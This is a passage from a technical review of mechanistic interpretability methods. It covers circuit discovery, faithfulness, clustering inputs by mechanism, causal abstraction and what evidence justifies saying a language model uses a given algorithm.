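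In each of these models, the researchers found a single direction in one layer that controls whether the answer comes from the prompt or from the model's own knowledge. Changing the value along this direction can change the answer from "England" to "France". The same direction also worked in related models that hadn't received the extra training, even when the prompt contained no instruction.

A spurious pathway could also change the answer in this way, so a researcher needs evidence that the model uses the direction in ordinary runs. Minder and colleagues found that models that were better at the task separated the two kinds of answer more clearly along this direction. This is evidence that the direction plays a role in the choice, but it doesn't show whether the model turns one source of information off or only gives it less weight. To find out, a researcher could move the value gradually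 from one setting to the other and record the scores of both "England" and "France", because the answer would change abruptly in either case, as soon as one score overtook the other.

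## Can a mixture be found without candidate algorithms?

The methods described so far begin with a candidate algorithm, so they can miss an algorithm that nobody thought to list. Researchers can instead measure which parts of the network matter for each input, group the inputs that depend on similar parts, and only then try to work out what the network does in each group.

### Attribution scores and circuits

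This work treats a language model as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and MLP blocks (layers of neurons that process each token separately). An edge joins two nodes when the output of one feeds into the other. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and a model with 8 billion parameters has about a million.

An edge's attribution score estimates how much the answer depends on that edge. A researcher can measure this directly by running an interchange intervention on the edge, with an altered prompt that has a different answer as the source, and recording how much the original answer's score changes. This takes a separate run for every edge, so most studies approximate the effect by multiplying the change in the edge's value by the gradient, which is the rate at which the answer's score responds to that value. If the value would change by 0.5 and the score rises by 2 per unit, the estimated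 effect is 1. This approximation scores every edge in a few runs.

The highest-scoring edges, often the top 5 percent, form a circuit. To test it, researchers keep those edges and fill all the others with values from the altered prompt. Let m be the gap between the scores of the right answer and the altered prompt's answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{no edges})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{no edges})}$$

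If the gap is 4 for the full model, 0 with no edges and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. It can exceed 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and it can fall below 0.

Researchers usually average the attribution scores over a whole dataset before choosing the edges. This produces one circuit however many mechanisms the dataset involves.

### One circuit for two tasks

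Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, examined what this averaging does to a known mixture. One of their tasks was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". Another was entity binding, the kind of list look-up for which Gur-Arieh and colleagues found three mechanisms. A prompt might place a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then ask what box D contains. The researchers found circuits for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each task alone and on an equal mix of the two:

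| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's two scores could easily conclude that the model handles both tasks in the same way. So high faithfulness doesn't show that the model uses a single mechanism.

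Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28 percent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 percent in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43 percent of the addition circuit's edges, yet it is equally faithful on addition. Many of the addition circuit's edges were apparently unnecessary, which is a reason for caution when comparing circuits by their edges.

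Averaging doesn't always hide a mixture. With a cruder estimate of the scores, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks reached 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

### Transfer between versions of a task

Two tasks as different as these are an easy case. Rai and colleagues also wrote 32 variants of four tasks, varying the wording, number of items or kind of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. A transfer failed if the transferred circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than random variation among test prompts could explain. The counts below combine three models. In indirect object identification, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

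| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One-way transfer, the most common outcome, has several possible explanations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight items scores only 0.27 on questions about the last item, while the last item's own circuit scores 0.93. But on questions about the first item, the last item's circuit scores 1.22 and the first item's own circuit scores 0.80. The last item's circuit might include everything needed for the first item and more, or the two positions might use different mechanisms that share some edges.

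A weak circuit can produce the same pattern. The GPT-2 circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the answer is the first name, has a faithfulness of 0.59 on those sentences and 0.52 on sentences that begin "When John and Mary". The transfer counts as a failure because the circuit for the second kind of sentence scores 0.85 there. But the first circuit was not very faithful even on its own sentences, and its score dropped by only 0.07 on the second kind.

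The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are better evidence of different mechanisms. In three of them, one for each model, the variants differ in whether the people have names or letters, as in "Person X". Another three pair the last list position with an earlier one. Some of these failures are narrow. For example, one shortfall between the fourth and eighth positions in Qwen2.5-7B was 5.9 percentage points, just above the threshold of 5.3. The threshold also accounts only for variation among test prompts, not for the chance that a new search would find a different circuit.

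That chance is considerable. Rai and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either one. When they split the examples of a single variant in half and found a circuit for each half, the overlap was 0.58. For pairs of variants, the median overlap was 0.54 with transfer both ways, 0.55 with transfer one way and 0.45 with no transfer. Only the pairs with no transfer overlap much less than two circuits found for the same variant.

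### Grouping inputs by their scores

If averaging hides a mixture, the inputs have to be separated before the scores are combined. Rai and colleagues do this by clustering:

1. Calculate an attribution score for every edge on each input.
2. For each input, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 percent of the total score, and mark every edge as in or out.
3. Compress these marks into 20 numbers that preserve as much of the variation between inputs as possible.
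4. Use a standard clustering algorithm to group inputs with similar numbers.
5. Find a circuit for each group and test it on new inputs.

The control repeats the last step with random groups of the same sizes.

When GPT-2 received a mix of name sentences and repeated sequences, clustering produced seven clusters, each containing inputs from only one task. Circuits from the sequence clusters were faithful on sequences and scored near zero on almost all the name sentences, and the reverse held for circuits from the name clusters. Circuits from random groups worked on both tasks.

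Within a task, the clusters mostly matched the variants for the seven pairs with no transfer, although the method never saw the labels. In four of these seven pairs, each variant also had circuits that worked on it but not on the other variant. Random groups produced this separation in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clusters had no consistent advantage over random groups.

The researchers had to set the number of clusters to the number of variants themselves, because the automatic rule they used across tasks typically chose about ten clusters when there were only two or three variants. For a real mixture, nobody would know the right number.

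Clusters can also follow the wording of a prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, clustering perfectly separated sums written in symbols from sums written as questions, such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" Yet when each kind's circuit was tested on the other kind, it came within 3 percentage points of that kind's own circuit or did better. The model has to process the two wordings differently, but the separation gives little reason to think it adds differently. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which need further testing.

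### The choice of parts

Whether inputs seem to share a mechanism also depends on the size of the parts that researchers examine. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples in six tasks, using five models. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. For each task, they then collected the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits.

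With the larger parts, this shared set made up a median of 89 percent of each example's circuit. The set wasn't specific to its task, though it looked like a stable mechanism for it. Disabling a task's own set reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's set. With neurons, the shared set made up only 4 percent of each circuit, but disabling it harmed performance on its own task far more than on others.

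Clustering by large parts could miss a mixture, since one MLP block contains thousands of neurons that may compute different things on different inputs. Clustering by neurons instead could put almost every input in its own cluster.

The low specificity of large parts is consistent with the failed transfers between tasks, because the two tests measure different things. Disabling a part that every task needs will harm all of them, but keeping only the edges that matter for addition can still leave out what entity binding needs.

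The scoring method also affects which circuit is found. Li and Subramani compared two ways of estimating attribution scores, and the resulting circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits found with the same method for two different tasks had a higher overlap, 0.56.

### Many circuits for the same inputs

A search can also return very different circuits for the same set of inputs. Exhaustive searches of tiny networks had already found many perfect circuits for one task, and Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report something similar in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They used gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit.

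For the name sentences, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 percent. Each circuit ranked the right name above the other every time, with all edges outside it set to zero. After 20 searches, the circuits still averaged over 99 percent accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

Chen and colleagues prove that such alternatives should exist under certain assumptions. Suppose each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the answer's score. If four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4, then the first and last together add 5, and so do the middle two. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of edges, so a large network will have many combinations with nearly equal totals. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, these small differences don't change the network's answer.

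The researchers argue that these circuits are all active when the model runs normally, but their results leave this uncertain. When they removed only the first circuit, the model chose the right name 46 percent of the time, about as often as guessing. Yet the remaining network included 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in the second circuit, which performs perfectly by itself. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the second circuit works only when most of the network is switched off. In the second case, testing the circuit by itself would show what its edges can do in isolation, not what they do in an ordinary run.

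Finding different circuits for two groups of inputs therefore isn't enough to show a mixture. The researcher should also repeat the search within each group, since two circuits found for the same inputs may differ just as much.

### Components and algorithms

Suppose the addition network computes X + Y with one set of neurons on some inputs and another set on the rest. The circuits would differ, but M^XY would describe both. Now suppose a single attention head adds any two numbers that reach it. It could add X and Y on some inputs, helping carry out M^XY, and add Y and Z on others, helping carry out M^YZ.

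In the entity-binding results, different parts of the model may run the same algorithm. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuits for the first and last of eight items failed to transfer in either direction. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely mostly on position at both ends of a list. The two circuits might therefore do the same positional look-up in different places, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues used longer lists.

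In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace what makes each attention head attend to a particular word. They split the score that determines a head's attention into separate directions and calculate how much each earlier part of the model contributes along each direction. They then remove the largest contributions until the head no longer attends strongly to that word, and these removed contributions become the edges of the circuit. Repeating this for earlier heads gives a circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model.

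When the researchers clustered these circuits for the name sentences, the circuits from GPT-2 split cleanly by whether the answer was the first or second name, while those from Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, split by the wording of the sentence.

In GPT-2, one head in layer 9 copies the right name to the output whether that name comes first or second, but it receives very different signals in the two cases. In a sentence that begins with "Jack and Kelly" and then has Jack give something away, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head uses that mark to pick out the name. The mark can't identify the answer when the answer comes first, so the head then relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A list of important heads would include this head in both cases, so it wouldn't show the difference.

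A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. Even if the interpretations are right, the two procedures could be branches of one algorithm that first checks the order of the names.

The words a head attends to are also a poor guide to its role. In Xu (2026), *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, disabling the five heads that attended most selectively to the right name lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points in the model OLMoE 1B-7B, but disabling the corresponding heads in Pythia 1B raised it by 7 points.

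Circuits can therefore suggest where to look, but a researcher still has to find out what information their parts carry. Interchange interventions can test this once the researcher has a candidate algorithm. For example, if two groups of inputs have separate circuits that both store X + Y, moving the value from one location to the other should change the sum as M^XY predicts, after allowing for any difference in how the two locations encode it.

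### Learning the variables

Another approach is to learn the algorithm's variables directly from neuron activity. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, assume that neurons influence one another only through a small number of hidden variables, which they call factors. Some neurons determine a factor's value, and the factor then affects later neurons.

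Suppose six neurons are connected through two factors, P and Q. Neurons 1 and 2 feed into P, while neurons 2 and 3 feed into Q. P affects neurons 4 and 5, and Q affects neurons 5 and 6. Someone who could see only which neurons affect which would have this table:

| Neuron | Neurons it affects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 5, 6 |

The first and third rows show the two factors, because neuron 1 feeds only into P and neuron 3 only into Q. The second row is a combination of the two. Saulus and colleagues call neurons like 1 and 3 anchors. They assume that every factor has at least one neuron that feeds only into it, and at least one that only it affects, like neurons 4 and 6 here.

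The paper's first theorem shows that, if the network has this structure, the model of the factors is a causal abstraction of the model of the neurons. The second shows that, with anchors, the table of effects determines which neurons belong to which factor, but not the factors' names. Recovering the table from data requires further assumptions, including that no unmeasured cause affects several neurons.

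The connections don't fully determine what a factor's values mean, because any reversible recoding of the values, such as swapping 0 and 1 throughout, leaves the neurons' behaviour the same. A third theorem limits the possible recodings to changes of scale and offset if each factor is a weighted sum of neurons. A fourth relates the learned model's error to how well the model fits the data.

In simulations with known factors, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones in cases where the factors should, in theory, be recoverable except for their scale and starting point.

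The researchers then trained five small networks to decide whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6. A natural method is to check whether the number is divisible by 2 and whether the sum of its digits is divisible by 3. The researchers fitted three factors to the activity of each network's 96 hidden neurons and measured the dependence between these factors and the quantities used in this method, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.72, compared with 0.07 for irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7.

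This comparison makes the result look stronger than it is, because the answer, divisibility by 6, is related to divisibility by 2 and 3. Among ordinary whole numbers, it has a correlation of 0.45 with divisibility by 2 and 0.63 with divisibility by 3 (original calculation). A factor that held only the final answer would therefore easily beat the irrelevant properties.

One learned factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, well above the 0.45 that the answer alone could produce, so the networks probably represent that property. For divisibility by 3, the correlation was only 0.32, which is weaker than the answer alone could produce. Saulus and colleagues note that the networks may use some other method that works only for numbers up to a million. They did not test whether changing a factor changes the network's behaviour as expected, and leave this for future work.

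The method requires the number of factors to be known in advance, and it assumes the same pattern of connections for every input. If a network switches between algorithms, the switch would have to appear as one of the factors. Otherwise, a researcher would first have to divide the inputs into groups and fit a separate model to each.

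## What must be shown before saying a model uses an algorithm?

Researchers usually sum up their result in a sentence such as "the network uses this algorithm", whether they start with a candidate algorithm or find one in the data. That sentence can have several meanings, which require different amounts of evidence. The table shows four of these meanings for M^XY in the addition network, from weakest to strongest.

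| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The network's answers match M^XY | Correct sums on the tested inputs | All seven candidates give the same sums |
| X + Y can be read from the hidden state | A probe that predicts X + Y on held-out inputs | The network may never use this information |
| Changing X + Y changes the answer as predicted | Interchanges for which the candidates predict different answers, with controls for a flexible mapping | The result may hold only for the tested inputs and interventions |
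| The same is true of new inputs and interventions | Further interchanges, with the alignment fixed in advance | Another algorithm may pass the same tests |

In the study of Alpaca and prices, the researchers swapped a learned linear subspace between two of the tested prompts. The answer usually matched the bound-checking algorithm, and did so far more often than with a random rotation. This is good evidence for the third claim in the table, but the summary "Alpaca checks the price against each bound" claims more than the interventions show. They don't show that Alpaca has no other method, or that it would handle prices in another currency in the same way.

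### Matching the wording to the evidence

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung concerns association, or whether A and B occur together. The middle rung concerns intervention, or whether changing A changes B. The highest rung concerns counterfactuals, such as whether changing A would have changed B for one input. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

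The main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusals from the hidden state shows only that the two are associated. If patching the hidden state makes the model refuse more often, the researcher has shown that the patch affects refusals on the tested prompts. But patching other parts of the network might have the same effect, so the researcher hasn't yet shown that this is the only refusal mechanism.

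Some counterfactual questions about a neural network are easy to answer because a researcher can run the same input again with one change. Showing that a mechanism is necessary or unique is much harder because the researcher must rule out every other route to the same answer.

Joshi and colleagues also estimated how often the wording of published claims goes beyond the evidence. They used a language model, with human oversight, to classify 185 claims from 50 papers. The wording of 99 claims (53.5 percent) could imply more than the method can show. A typical case was a patching experiment described with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit".

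This figure depends heavily on how one reads such words. It falls to 47 percent if conventional phrases count as harmless. Seven language models that classified the claims from a fixed prompt gave figures from 34 to 66 percent. The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes", which the study places on the highest rung and the accompanying checklist on the lowest. Joshi and colleagues stress that the count concerns wording and doesn't show that the findings are wrong.

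### What counts as running an algorithm?

Even with perfect intervention results, researchers can disagree about whether a network really runs an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define implementation as agreement under intervention. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. Intervening on L and translating the resulting state into H's variables must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running H:

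$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here i is an intervention on the network, τ translates states, and ω translates interventions. The researcher may first change the network's coordinates, for instance by rotating them as DAS does.

The argument for this definition is that a causal explanation should let us predict what would happen if something were different. When the equation holds, we can use the algorithm to predict correctly the effect of any change to its variables, and a researcher can change one variable without disturbing the others. For a single, precisely defined behaviour, it is hard to see what more an explanation could provide.

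The main objection is that too many algorithms meet the definition. If any reversible mapping is allowed, a large enough network implements every algorithm that solves its task, as the theorem on non-linear mappings shows. In a small example from Geiger and colleagues, an algorithm receives four symbols, checks whether the first two match (B₁) and whether the last two match (B₂), and outputs 1 if both checks have the same result. A circuit gives the same answers but has different internal variables. D₁ is 1 if the first two symbols match, and D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four symbols.

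The circuit has no variable for the second pair, but a change of coordinates creates one, because the second pair match exactly when D₁ equals D₂. The circuit therefore implements the algorithm under this definition. But setting B₁ to 0 while leaving B₂ alone requires a strange intervention. The researcher must hold D₁ at 0 and give D₂ a new rule that makes it 1 when the second pair differ. This rule adds a separate comparison of the second pair, which the original circuit didn't have.

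Geiger and colleagues accept this as implementation, but they add that a true claim of implementation may explain very little. They think the permitted mappings should depend on the purpose of the explanation. Researchers usually want to predict what a system will do on new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child solves this task with shapes and faces by comparing the two items in each pair. If she can tell up from down, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. This prediction assumes that she will use the same internal variable to compare arrows as she does to compare faces, and a contrived mapping gives no reason to expect that.

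On a more pragmatic view, several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps researchers control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues apply this view to the dispute over subspace patching. Defenders of DAS could argue that its explanations still allowed prediction and control, even if a patch used a normally inactive pathway.

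Some large laboratories have also turned to practical goals. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully, now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata, however, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models, and that the outlook for mechanistic accounts is much better than many had feared.

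Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is weak evidence about other tasks unless it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. For example, a patch might prevent harmful answers in testing only because the test prompts share a feature that real requests lack. A pragmatist who wants to rely on an explanation beyond the tests therefore also needs identifiability, but only enough to determine the predictions that matter.

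On a stricter view, a network takes one particular series of steps, so two incompatible accounts of those steps can't both be right. Explanations can coexist if they have different purposes or levels of detail, but Méloux and colleagues kept both the same and still found thousands of conflicting explanations of one small XOR network. They discuss three ways to narrow the list:

- Prefer the simplest explanation. But it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more neuron, and simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.
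- Require an explanation to account for the whole network, including evidence that the parts it leaves out don't matter.
- Require several kinds of test to support the same explanation. This helps most when the tests could fail for different reasons, since two methods that both assume linear representations can make the same mistake.

Another reason to favour simple algorithms, according to Geiger and colleagues, is that people and neural networks both seem to learn in ways that favour compact solutions. This makes a simple candidate more plausible but doesn't rule out the others.

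These views lead to different conclusions when two mixtures assign an input to different algorithms and no permitted intervention can distinguish the mixtures. Under the definition based on agreement, the network implements both. A pragmatist can use either one to predict the effects of permitted interventions. Someone who wants a unique explanation has to leave that input unassigned.

### An explanation that names the wrong cause

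An explanation can pass every permitted test and still be wrong about what causes the output. Suppose a network has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. An internal variable X₃ copies X₁, and the output copies X₃. X₂ has no effect on the output, but it always equals X₁.

A researcher proposes an algorithm in which X₃ copies X₂ instead. The last two rows of the table show inputs that never occur.

| Input (X₁, X₂) | Intervention | Network's output | Proposed algorithm's output |
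|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Set X₃ to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Set X₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | None | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | None | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm is right in every permitted case, even though it includes an input that has no effect. The same problem arises with addition if Z equals X + Y in every input.

One reply is that every causal explanation depends on assumptions about the inputs. For any network, we could build another that behaves identically on all the tested inputs and differently on a new one. Any explanation based on those tests could fail on the new input, so the example doesn't reveal a special weakness of causal methods.

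A second reply is to limit the explanation to inputs where X₁ equals X₂. Such limits are often reasonable, because networks can learn methods that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones. This limit makes the predictions correct, but the researcher is still claiming that X₂ causes the output. To correct that, the researcher has to test an input such as (1, 0), or make the weaker claim that the output depends on at least one of the two inputs.

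### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Variables that a network really uses should help predict its behaviour on new kinds of input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They found alignments using ordinary prompts for five tasks, then altered the prompts for each task in two ways and tried to predict whether the model would answer the altered prompts correctly.

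Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, needs no examples of wrong answers. It takes the aligned variable's value from the new prompt and patches it into several earlier runs in which the model answered correctly. In the name sentences, for example, the variable records whether the answer is the first or second name. If the model answers a new prompt with the first name, the patch should make it choose the first name in the earlier runs too. The more consistently this happens, the higher the estimated probability that the new answer is correct.

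The researchers compared this method with the model's confidence and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This table shows results for one altered version of each task and for the best-scoring variant of the confidence method.

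| Task | Change to the prompts | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price between two bounds? | Different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Name sentences | Names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts such as a city's country | Different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam | Distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
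| Following an instruction | Different wording | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten tests, and its average score was 13.84 percent higher than that of earlier methods. The advantage came from the unfamiliar prompts. On ordinary price prompts, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. When the currency changed, the probe's score fell to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation's fell to 0.86.

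The score of 0.86 also depends on extracting the answer from the model's text. A simpler version of the method, which compares only the first few words, scored 0.62 on the same prompts, about the same as confidence. The gain was small on the multiple-choice exam too. Its questions range from law to algebra and share little besides their format, so the researchers had only a very incomplete algorithm to work with.

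Some variables in early layers had very high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) but were poor at predicting the model's errors. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the model computes those variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. They propose that when two alignments have similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts whether the model answers correctly.

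This is some of the best evidence that an alignment can remain useful on inputs that weren't used to find it. But the study predicts only whether an answer is correct, so it can't show which of two algorithms produced a correct answer. To test a mixture, a researcher could fix both the alignments and the rule that assigns inputs to algorithms, then predict the results of interchanges on new inputs where the algorithms disagree.

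### What "on 75 percent of inputs" should mean

A claim that a network uses algorithm A on 75 percent of inputs needs five further details. For the Boolean task that Pîslar and colleagues gave GPT-2 small, they are:

| Detail | Boolean task |
|---|---|
| Set of inputs | All 64 expressions, each counted once |
| Candidates | 12 algorithms and the trivial model |
| Alignment | A separate linear subspace for each candidate, learned by DAS at layer 10 |
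| Interventions | Interchanges in both directions between inputs in the same cell |
| Threshold | The share of interchanges within a cell that must match, from 80 to 100 percent |

The threshold alone can change the conclusion. The same experiment supports the claim that a single candidate covers at most half of the inputs if the threshold is 100 percent, and all of them if it is 80 percent.

A candidate algorithm's share of the listed expressions could differ from its share of what people actually type if some expressions are much more common than others. The researcher should also report each candidate's score on inputs assigned to the other candidates, and how many of the successful interchanges were supposed to change the answer.

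The checklist from Joshi and colleagues adds two useful items: the alternatives the researcher hasn't ruled out and the cases where the claim doesn't apply.

On the Boolean task, M^X and M^X′ together reached 75 percent. This means that a greedy search at layer 10 of one GPT-2 small network found two groups containing 48 of the 64 expressions. Within each group, every interchange matched that group's candidate at a location learned for that candidate. The search didn't score interchanges between the groups, and a patch with no effect could also have covered 48 expressions.
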